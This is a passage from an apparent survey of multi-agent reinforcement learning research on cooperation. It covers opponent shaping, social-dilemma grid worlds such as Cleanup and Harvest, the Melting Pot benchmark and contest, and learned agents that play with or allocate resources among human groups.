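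1. **A learning-aware agent extorts naive learners.** It learns to do so even if it starts by always defecting, and the policies it learns closely resemble Press and Dyson's.
2. **Two extorters that train against each other learn to cooperate.** Each one's policy makes cooperation pay for the other, so when both follow their own gradients, both become more cooperative.
3. **The population must contain both kinds of agent.** Naive learners give the others a reason to stop defecting and start extorting. Other learning-aware agents then turn extortion into cooperation. In groups without naive learners, the agents never escaped mutual defection, because they couldn't observe how their behaviour changed another agent's learning.

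In a mixed population, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after a naive learner cooperates, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more.

This account also explains LOLA's behavior. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its real opponent's policy. After one or two simulated learning steps, the learner still behaves much like the real opponent, so LOLA combines the effects of both kinds of partner. After 20 steps, the learner's behavior is too far from the real opponent's. Two LOLA agents that simulated 20 steps tried to extort each other and earned little.

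Those results used exact gradients. To learn from sampled play, Meulemans and colleagues developed a policy-gradient method that doesn't need the opponent's parameters or learning rule. A naive learner typically updates its policy from a batch of B games played in parallel, so a move in one game affects its behaviour in all B games of the next round of play. The method therefore credits each move with

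(rewards in the rest of this game + rewards in all later games across the batch) / B

An earlier method, M-FOS, divides only the later rewards by the batch size B. With the batch size of 16 used in these experiments, it gives the current game 16 times too much weight, and agents trained with it defected. With the correct weights, agents that met naive learners in three quarters of their training games extorted those learners and cooperated with one another. The correctly weighted method also worked in a small grid world where cooperation takes many moves.

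### Cooperation through memory and varied opponents

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., February 2026) found that the same agent can act as both a naive learner and a learning-aware agent, so the population doesn't need separate agents for the two roles. An agent with memory can adapt to its opponent during a game while its network stays fixed, which is called in-context learning. This makes it a naive learner within a game, and updates to its network between games let it learn to exploit other agents that adapt.

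Each learning agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, drawn at random for each opponent. The learners used a small recurrent network that could remember all 100 rounds of a game, and nothing told them which kind of opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues trained them in two ways. One was advantage actor-critic, which is close to the basic actor-critic loop. The other, predictive policy improvement, works as follows:

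1. A network learns from recorded games to predict the agent's next action, observation and reward. The first recordings are 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.
2. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds after each possible action. The average simulated reward gives an estimate Q̂(a).
3. The agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to p(a) · exp(0.01 · Q̂(a)), where p(a) is the network's own prediction. If the network predicts cooperation with a probability of 50%, and cooperating earns 10 more points in the simulations, the probability rises to 52.5%.
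4. After 20,000 new games, the network starts afresh and learns from all the recordings so far. The whole cycle runs 30 times.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with one another across ten random seeds. The researchers then removed parts of the set-up:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Cooperation |
| The same, but agents learn at the start which opponent they face | Defection |
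| Learners only | Defection |

In the second case, each agent received either a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learner. The opponents were as varied as before, but an agent no longer had to work out from their moves how to treat them. This is good evidence that inferring the opponent's strategy matters, and that variety alone isn't enough. The third case is harder to interpret for the predictive method, because the researchers also replaced its initial recordings with games of random moves.

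They also tested each step of the proposed mechanism separately:

- **Adapting:** An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and find the best response within a game.
- **Extorting:** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share. It earned about 0.9 with the predictive method and about 1.25 with actor-critic, where mutual cooperation pays 1.
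- **Cooperating:** Two extorters from the previous step then trained against each other. With the predictive method, they became more cooperative both within games and over the course of training. With actor-critic, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection.

The last step is therefore less reliable with actor-critic agents, although they did cooperate in the full mixed population. Another limitation is the fixed length of 100 rounds, because an agent that could reason backwards from the last round would have no reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues rely on their networks being too small to reason this way.

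The game leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult. Each player has only two actions, one of which is always cooperative, and sees exactly what the other did. When a dilemma is spread over space and time, an agent must first work out which sequences of moves help or harm others, perhaps without seeing every move. With several players, punishing one defector may also hurt the cooperators. Five random numbers are enough to generate a wide range of simple strategies in this game, but there is no equally simple way to generate varied opponents for a complex world. Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could apply to large language models, which also learn in context, but they tested only small networks trained on this game.

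### Exploration when agents share one network

In these experiments, each learner had its own network. Many larger systems use one network for all agents so that training needs less data, as the MAPPO teams in StarCraft did. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) studied how sharing a network affects cooperation. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one Q-learning network, whose input was the last moves of an agent and its neighbours.

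The agents chose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes choices more random. The researchers lowered τ gradually during training and compared different temperature schedules, with 30 random seeds for each setting. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the decline was largest when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. All the tests used the same low temperature with learning switched off, so the difference came from what the network had learned rather than from extra random moves.

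Weng and Lee suggest that the shared network has to combine conflicting experience from agents in different situations. To test this, they split the population into ten random groups, each with its own network. Cooperation became somewhat less sensitive to high levels of exploration, but it was so much lower overall that they had to set the threshold for collapse at 15%, compared with 55% for the single network.

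The agents' limited input is a better-supported explanation. An agent that sees only its neighbours' last moves can't tell whether four cooperating neighbours are reliable partners or are exploring at random. When Weng and Lee added both the current temperature and the stage of training to the input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding only one helped at some levels of exploration but not at high ones.

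## Shared resources in grid worlds: from Gathering to Melting Pot

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing the action "cooperate". In a shared orchard, an agent can only walk, turn, eat apples and perhaps fire a beam, and whether it is cooperating depends on how a long series of those moves affects the other agents. It has to learn both whether and how to cooperate, usually at the same time.

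### Finding the dilemma inside a game

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave a definition for such games. It starts with two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, and the average return when a policy from one set meets a policy from the same set or the other:

- R, for each player when both cooperate;
- P, for each player when both defect;
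- S, for a cooperator who meets a defector;
- T, for a defector who meets a cooperator.

The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both tempt players to defect. The third condition means that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Because fear alone is enough, this definition is wider than the one used so far for social dilemmas and includes the stag hunt, where nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates.

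To measure the four payoffs, researchers train some agents in conditions that produce peaceful behaviour and others in conditions that produce aggression. They then freeze the policies, pair them in every combination, and run episodes until each pairing's average rewards settle. Suppose two peaceful agents collect 50 apples each, two aggressive ones collect 25 each, and in a mixed pair the aggressive agent gets 70 and the peaceful one 10. Then R = 50, P = 25, S = 10 and T = 70. These values meet all the conditions, with both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S), so the game contains a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the chosen policies as well as the game, and a different kind of aggression could give different payoffs.

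### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an eaten apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. This earns no points but leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained by Q-learning, for 40 million steps. The agents fired most when apples grew back slowly and a removed player stayed out for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful, since one player couldn't eat them all.

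In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey earns a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when this distance or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, a difference that a payoff table would not show. Leibo and colleagues attribute it to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. They argue that aggression is harder in Gathering because the agent has to aim at a moving target, whereas a peaceful player can almost ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because it requires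 coordinating with a partner whom a lone hunter can ignore.

A low rate of firing doesn't prove restraint, because the agent may never have learned to aim. Patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in both of these games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging a rival brings a reward only later.

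### Cleanup and Harvest

Two larger games became the standard tests, one about providing a shared good and the other about not using one up. The rules below come from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021).

In Cleanup, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing above a certain level of pollution. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean. Cleaning benefits every player, but each player earns more if someone else does it.

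In Harvest, 16 players share an orchard where apples grow back only near other apples:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

A patch with one apple left is unlikely to recover within the 1,000-step episode, and a patch with none never regrows. A player alone would have no reason to eat the last apple until near the end of the episode, but when other players are present, they may take any apple it leaves.

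In the 2021 tests, self-interested agents trained with V-MPO, an actor-critic method, collected an average of 16.3 apples each in the open orchard, while agents that moved at random collected 30.0. Training left the group worse off because each agent became good at eating apples, and together they stripped the patches bare.

A second version of Harvest puts the apples in rooms, each with an entrance that one player can defend. Self-interested V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 apples in this version. An agent that keeps others out by zapping them with a beam can count on eating the room's later apples itself, so it has a reason to leave some unpicked now. The walls turn one shared problem into many separate ones that self-interested agents can solve.

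### Adding motives to the reward

When the layout of the world can't be changed, a researcher can change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

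where rᵢ is its ordinary reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the others. Each e is a running total of a player's recent rewards in which older ones count for less, since players rarely eat at the same moment. The α term penalises having less than others, which amounts to envy, and the β term penalises having more, which amounts to guilt.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where it gave agents a reason to clean. Envy worked best in Harvest, where it led agents to use the beam against players who took too much. Both motives give agents earlier feedback. An agent that overeats normally loses reward only much later, when the orchard is bare, but it receives the penalty for inequality immediately.

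Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. The bonus compares two predictions of another agent's next action: one given what the influencer actually did, and one averaged over everything it could have done. This resembles the counterfactual baseline in COMA. If another player would turn left 50% of the time on average but turns left 90% of the time after the influencer's move, the bonus for that move is

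0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

Groups with this bonus collected more in Cleanup and Harvest than groups without it. One influencer moved only when it was going after apples, so others could tell from its movement where there was food.

One objection is that these motives build in the result, since agents designed to dislike unfairness can be expected to act fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. With β = 0.5 and no envy, the defector's reward falls to 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. This is less than the 1 it would get by cooperating, so the agents are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

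In the same example, the changed rewards don't guarantee cooperation. Cooperating against a defector still gives −1 and defecting gives 0, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The agents now face a stag hunt, which learners often fail to solve. In Cleanup they must also discover that the river matters, how to clean it and when to go. The reward formula doesn't refer to the river, and the researchers judge success by the apples collected. People do have the kind of preferences the formula describes, so the method is a reasonable way to study how agents with human-like motives come to cooperate. It can't show that purely self-interested learners would cooperate. Opponent shaping tries to achieve that without changing the rewards.

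The objection applies less to the influence bonus, because the bonus rewards an agent for changing another agent's behaviour whether or not the change helps. An agent could earn it by blocking another's path, for example, so it is less certain to lead to cooperation in another game.

### Melting Pot: a familiar game with unfamiliar players

All of these agents were tested with their training partners. Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues, 2021) instead tests agents with partners they did not train with. The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version with more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

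1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, on a game by any method they like. They have unlimited access to the game but never to the strangers.
2. The test puts some of these agents into the same game with a background population of bots. The agents can't learn any further.
3. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone. The bots' rewards don't count.

If the focal agents outnumber the bots, the scenario is in resident mode. If the bots outnumber them, it is in visitor mode.

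The designers train the bots with reinforcement learning too, but with special rewards for chosen events, such as cleaning. For more complicated behaviour, they train a bot to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning.

Cleanup shows why both modes are needed. In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four bots that clean the river and rarely eat, so the visitors should notice this and eat. In one resident scenario, four focal agents live with three bots that eat and never clean, so some of the four have to clean even though nearly half the players won't help. Always eating works well in the first scenario but is disastrous in the second, and always cleaning earns little in the first.

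Other scenarios penalize agents that judge their partners too quickly. In one, four bots alternate between eating for 250 steps and cleaning the river for 250. A visitor that permanently stops cooperating after meeting a free rider would do so before the bots started cleaning.

### How agents trained for the group fared

Leibo and colleagues trained three actor-critic methods for a billion steps per game, each in a self-interested and a prosocial version. Prosocial agents share all rewards equally during training, so each learns to raise the group's average. The table gives the average return per focal agent for V-MPO.

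| Game and company | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | | |
| Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Three visitors among four cleaners | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Four residents with three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| **Harvest, open orchard** | | |
| Training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Fourteen residents with two greedy bots | 16.2 | 24.5 |
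| Ten residents with six greedy bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, eight players** | | |
| Training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Six residents with two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| One visitor among seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |

Prosocial agents did far better among themselves in all three games. In Harvest, two greedy bots removed most of that advantage, and six reversed it, because the bots took the apples that restrained agents left on the tree. Across the whole suite, prosocial agents scored lower than self-interested ones. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be able to switch between prosocial and self-interested behavior depending on the other players.

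The collapse in Cleanup may be due less to exploitation than to how the agents were trained. When all seven players were copies of one prosocial agent, with no free riders, the average score was still only 13.5. During training, some agents had probably learned always to clean and others always to eat. The test draws its residents at random, and if it draws too few cleaners, the orchard stays bare whoever the visitors are. Training also explains why the self-interested agents scored only 280.5 among the cleaners, while an agent trained directly on that scenario scored 722.6. The self-interested agents had trained in an orchard with almost no apples, so they had little practice at picking them.

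These raw figures are safer to interpret than the normalised scores that many comparisons use, which run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Agapiou and colleagues warn that normalised scores can mislead. In the Coin Game, which LOLA's developers also used, random agents did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, though none had learned to cooperate. The ranking of methods also changed between years. In 2021, V-MPO came first and the plainest actor-critic method came last. In 2022 the plain method came first, probably because the researchers had given it a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had.

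### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 used four of the games: Cleanup; an eight-player prisoner's dilemma; a berry-planting game for 16 players with conflicting tastes; and Territory, where nine players claim walls for income and can permanently remove one another. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that more than 600 people took part. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents and could study 22 of the scenarios. The final used 51 unseen scenarios, and eight of the 23 teams that reached it beat the organisers' best baseline.

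The developers of the winning entry wrote a separate set of rules for each game and used no learning. In Cleanup, the agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others eat. A cleaner goes to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players are in the water. It returns to the river after three steps without seeing an apple. A person who understands the game can write down this division of labour in an afternoon, while seven independent learners need millions of games to reach it. The developers could also adjust a rule after watching their agents fail. Trivedi and colleagues think learned policies would have the advantage in games with rules that are harder to understand.

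The agents also used the line at the wall to recognise their teammates. In Territory, the winner's agents began by turning and firing their claiming beam in a fixed routine, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger to attack. Learned entries used similar tricks. One combined value decomposition, the method that preceded QMIX, with hand-set strategies. Its agents were meant to recognise one another in the berry game by turning blue, but its developers had mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

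Such signals are conventions, and here they helped agents cooperate with their own kind in ways that harmed everyone else. In one game of Territory, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared its land. Teams with high scores often left the bots with low returns, and this was worst among the hand-written entries. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote the welfare of all, but they ranked teams by the focal agents' returns alone. They had expected teams to submit learning agents, which they thought wouldn't exploit the difference between the definition and the score. They now recommend also scoring how focal agents affect the bots, and ranking teams game by game, since the top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others.

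### Did the best entries cooperate?

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest data to examine which social abilities explained the high scores. The organisers had tagged every scenario with the abilities it calls for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers kept seven of these tags and fitted a model to each entry. The model predicts the entry's score on a scenario by multiplying seven factors, one for each ability. Each factor is the entry's estimated chance of having the ability if the scenario calls for it, and otherwise the entry's base rate, which is the same for all seven abilities.

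An entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a 50% chance of being able to reciprocate has a predicted score of 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in situations that require no ability and 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37 in situations that require only reciprocity. Entries near the top of the ranking had clearly higher base rates, so much of their lead came from situations that required no particular cooperation. Some lower-ranked entries did better at reciprocity and at following conventions.

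This is a useful correction to the ranking, but the estimates are rough. Some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios, and the researchers dropped every tag associated with higher rather than lower scores. They also excluded some entries because the model predicted them too poorly.

The advance here is in measurement, and stronger learning methods aren't always tested with unfamiliar agents. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, reports that agents which learn a model of their world and communicate outperformed IPPO on four Melting Pot games, but it gave all agents a shared reward and left out the unfamiliar bots. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers 20 mixed-motive games based on business relationships. Researchers can switch each game between private and shared rewards, which makes it easier to tell whether results come from the learning method or the reward structure. However,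 each action is a single number, so the games lose the reason for moving to grid worlds, which was to make agents learn how to cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest organisers' next contest, which was text-based and used language-model agents.

### Bots as stand-ins for people

Agapiou and colleagues suggest that an agent's effect on the bots may indicate how it would affect humans. That depends on how closely the bots resemble people, but the designers built them to represent particular strategies rather than to imitate people. Some cooperate until someone defects on them, then defect against everybody for the rest of the game. People might forgive, hold a grudge against only the offender or warn the others. The bots also keep the same policy for the whole test, while people learn from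 one game to the next and would soon recognise an agent that always leaves the cleaning to them.

In one version of Harvest, each room has two entrances, so two players have to guard it together, each trusting the other to hold its entrance and not eat too many apples. The designers wanted bots that would make trustworthy partners but couldn't get agents to learn trust, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then stayed on its own side, guarded its entrance and left the other half of the apples alone. An agent that works well with such a bot has learned to rely on a partner that behaves predictably. Testing whether it could earn the trust of a person, who can leave, retaliate or change their mind, requires an experiment with people in the game.

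## Learned agents in groups of people: public goods and common resources

A trained agent can play alongside a group of people as an equal, with its own moves and payoff, or it can stay outside the game and divide up money or recommend who should interact with whom. The people's interests conflict in both cases, but the agent can gain by defecting only if it is a player.

### S#: a partner that talks

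People often reach cooperation by talking, even when their messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) added cheap talk to a learning algorithm in *Cooperating with machines*. They first compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games. The best, S++, soon cooperated with copies of itself, but with people it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Their new algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), adds messages to S++ and learns during the game instead of training beforehand.

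Take the prisoner's dilemma with Press and Dyson's payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects).

1. Before play, S# uses the rules of the game to compute a set of strategies, called experts. Some offer a deal, such as always cooperating (3 points each) or taking turns to defect (2.5 each on average), and punish a partner who breaks it. Others offer a deal without punishment, and one is a simple reinforcement learner.
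2. S# estimates the most that each expert could earn per round. It keeps the experts that could reach its aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff it currently considers achievable.
3. Among these, it looks for experts that fit the plan its partner last proposed. If there are none, it ignores the proposal.
4. It picks one of the remaining experts by a rule that accepts a good enough result instead of searching for the best. The expert sends messages from a fixed list.
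5. S# follows that expert for m rounds.
6. It updates its aspiration level to λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R, where R is its average payoff over those rounds and λ is between 0 and 1. Then it updates its experts and returns to step 2.

If λᵐ is 0.9, an aspiration of 4 falls to 3.7 after a stretch that averages 1 point. S# accepts an offer of mutual cooperation only once its aspiration is 3 or lower, so it may try for the larger share before accepting an equal one.

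S# punishes a partner that breaks a deal until the partner has fewer points than it would have had by keeping it. A partner that defects gets 5 points instead of 3, and S# then defects too, which limits the partner to 1 point per round. After one round of punishment the partner has 6 points, the same as if it had kept the deal. After two it has 7 instead of 9, and S# sends a message saying that it forgives the partner. S# gives less weight to messages from partners that break their promises, and it stops sending messages if they keep ignoring its proposals.

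In the final study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken (where both players do badly if neither gives way) and a turn-taking game. The screen did not show whether their partner was a person or S#.

| Pair | Mutual cooperation without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| A person and S# | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
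| Two copies of S# | About as frequent as in the other pairs with messages | Far more consistent than in the other pairs |

Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their scores, and a sizeable share broke their promises. S# rarely did either. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if the people had been as loyal and honest as S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, but its partners rated it about as highly as they rated people, and many couldn't tell whether they were playing with S# or a person.

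The result depends heavily on the messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of how to cooperate without them, notes that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it sends no messages.

### When people know that a machine is playing

Hiding S#'s identity may have helped it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier evidence of a "machine penalty", in which people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person but cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it. The penalty is clearest in single games without communication, so it may affect a partner like S# less, since S# talks and plays many rounds.

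Whether a player is labeled human or AI may matter less in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a bot played ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a shared fund. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot was scripted to always contribute, never contribute or match the others' contributions. People's cooperation depended on what the group did, regardless of the label. However, players received only anonymous group feedback, so they couldn't blame the bot in particular. Because the bot was scripted, the study is also evidence about people rather than about learned agents.

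*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that language models, too, can react differently from people to the same warning. The study also placed 240 people in rooms of 20 that included 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents. Rooms that needed more people filled first, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of adding agents from differences between early and late arrivals.

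### A redistribution rule that won votes

An agent that divides a shared fund can change what people gain by cooperating. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained one to divide the fund in a way that players would vote for. Four players play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player chooses how much to give to the fund, which grows by 60% before the payout.

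Suppose A has 10 coins and the others have 4 each. Together they give 11, so the fund pays out 17.6. The table shows the payouts under three hand-written rules.

| Player | Gives | Equal shares | In proportion to coins given | In proportion to the fraction of own coins given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
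| D | 0 of 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin given. D ends the round with 8.4 coins and B with 4.4, so this is a social dilemma. Paying players in proportion to the coins they give removes the dilemma but preserves A's advantage. The last rule favours people who give a large share of what they have, but under it the richest player gave less when the others were poorer.

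The researchers trained human proxies, in this case recurrent networks, on pilot games. Each of these simulated players votes for one rule over another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is the difference between the player's total payouts under the two rules, divided by the player's coins per round. A difference of 1 gives an 80% chance of a vote. The researchers divided by the player's coins because this predicted real votes best in the pilot games. It also means that an extra coin raises d by 2.5 times as much for B as for A, which gives the agent a reason to favour poorer players.

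The agent learned by a policy-gradient method without a critic. In each of 10,000 updates, it played simulated games against the strongest hand-written rule (the last in the table) and changed its own rule to win more votes. Groups of people then played under the learned rule and one rival, and voted on which to use again.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
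| In proportion to coins given | 740 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained with self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembles the last rule in the payout table, but it pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half their coins. Its lead over that rule disappeared when the three poorer players had only 2 coins each.

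Human data mattered when players started with unequal amounts. In that case, the rule trained with self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players. That should have won a majority, but the richest player soon stopped giving, which left less for everyone. When all players started with the same amount, this rule and the one trained on human data were about equally popular. The human referees were former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 per vote. They rewarded poorer players too little for contributing a large share of what they had.

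### Recommending who plays with whom

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to advise on links between players, without changing the payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, 16 people choose whether to cooperate with all or none of their neighbours in a network. Cooperating costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. A player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, gets 0.30 by defecting and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 by cooperating. If everyone cooperates, a player with four neighbours gets 0.20. After each round, the agent recommends links to make or break, and the players can refuse.

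The simulated players were simpler than those in the voting study. Each cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃r + θ)))

where s is its number of neighbours, n is how many of them cooperated, r is the fraction that cooperated, and θ is the player's own tendency to cooperate. Other probabilities determine whether it accepts a recommendation. McKee and colleagues fitted these numbers to the behaviour of real groups that played without the trained agent. The agent then learned by advantage actor-critic over as many as 50 million simulated rounds, with rewards for the players' earnings and the quality of its recommendations.

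In the test with real people, about 70% cooperated in the first round. By the last round the rates were:

| Recommendations | Groups of 16 | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cluster the cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained agent almost always recommended links between cooperators and advised defectors to drop their links with each other. Early on, it also recommended many links between defectors and cooperators, but it advised breaking more of these later. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

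McKee and colleagues turned this pattern into a table of probabilities based on the two players' last choices and the round number. For example, the probability of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their link is 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the last round. In 14 new groups, the table worked as well as the neural network. Two other controls produced dense networks without regard to who cooperated, and cooperation fell under both.

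The learned agent's lead over clustering may depend on how the researchers implemented clustering. That baseline builds on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which bots reshaped links using only local information and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The set-ups differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but hand-written rules can increase cooperation too.

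### Managing a resource that grows back

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a common pool that can run out, whereas each round of the voting study started with new coins. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an allocator divides units among four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40%.

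Suppose the allocator hands out all 200 units, 50 to each player. The pool refills if the players return 143 in total, so each can keep about 14 without shrinking it. If three players return 36 each and the fourth keeps all 50, the pool refills only to 108 × 1.4 = 151. An equal rule then gives everyone 38, including the player who returned nothing. A proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned, so three players get 50 and the fourth gets nothing. The fourth player then has nothing to return and can never rejoin.

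The researchers trained recurrent networks to imitate the players in 537 recorded games. They then used a policy-gradient method to train an allocator with memory to maximise what the simulated players kept over 40 rounds. In the first test, 40 groups of four people played under each rule:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Players left in those games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All four |
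| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | All four |
| Proportional | 60% | Never all four |
| Learned | 65% | All four in more than half |

Players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, the best of the alternatives, and their earnings were more equal. The agent divided the pool more evenly when it was large. When the pool was small, the agent stopped giving to players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer.

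As in the network study, the researchers wrote a simple version. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest proportionally, with

w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the size of the pool. With a full pool, w is 1. It falls to 0.32 at 190 units and to 0.002 at 151, so a player who returned nothing gets a useful share only when the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, this rule matched the agent's total earnings and distributed them more equally.

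The researchers then retrained the agent on 990 games. It produced higher earnings than the simple rule, but players preferred the simple rule and called it fairer and easier to understand. Their preference may partly reflect the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the agent's goal.

### Do the rules still work when people adapt?

Each of these agents learned from simulated players that reproduce how people behaved under earlier rules, but people may behave differently once they understand a new rule. The common-pool study has the best evidence on this problem. Its simulated players predicted how real groups would respond to the simple rule, although their training data contained no games under it. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with the retrained agent but fell under the proportional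 rule, even though the instructions for that rule stated how much players could keep without shrinking the pool.

*From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving people a default amount to take from a shared resource. A high default increased what they took and a low one reduced it, but both effects faded during the game. The effect of the pool's allocator may have lasted because the allocator controls what players receive, whereas a default is only a suggestion. The network agent also only makes suggestions, and its groups played a single game of 15 rounds, so its effect might fade as well.

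Three games in one sitting also give people little time to find loopholes. A player who knows that the allocator soon makes generous offers again after someone keeps everything could repeatedly keep everything and wait for the next generous offer. The testers in Capture the Flag needed hours of practice to find their opponents' weakness, while participants in the common-pool study had neither that much time nor a special reward for looking.

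*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the allocator to networks of overlapping pools, but tests it only on simulated players, whose behavior is based on a formula from evolutionary game theory rather than on human data.

### Who is cooperating?

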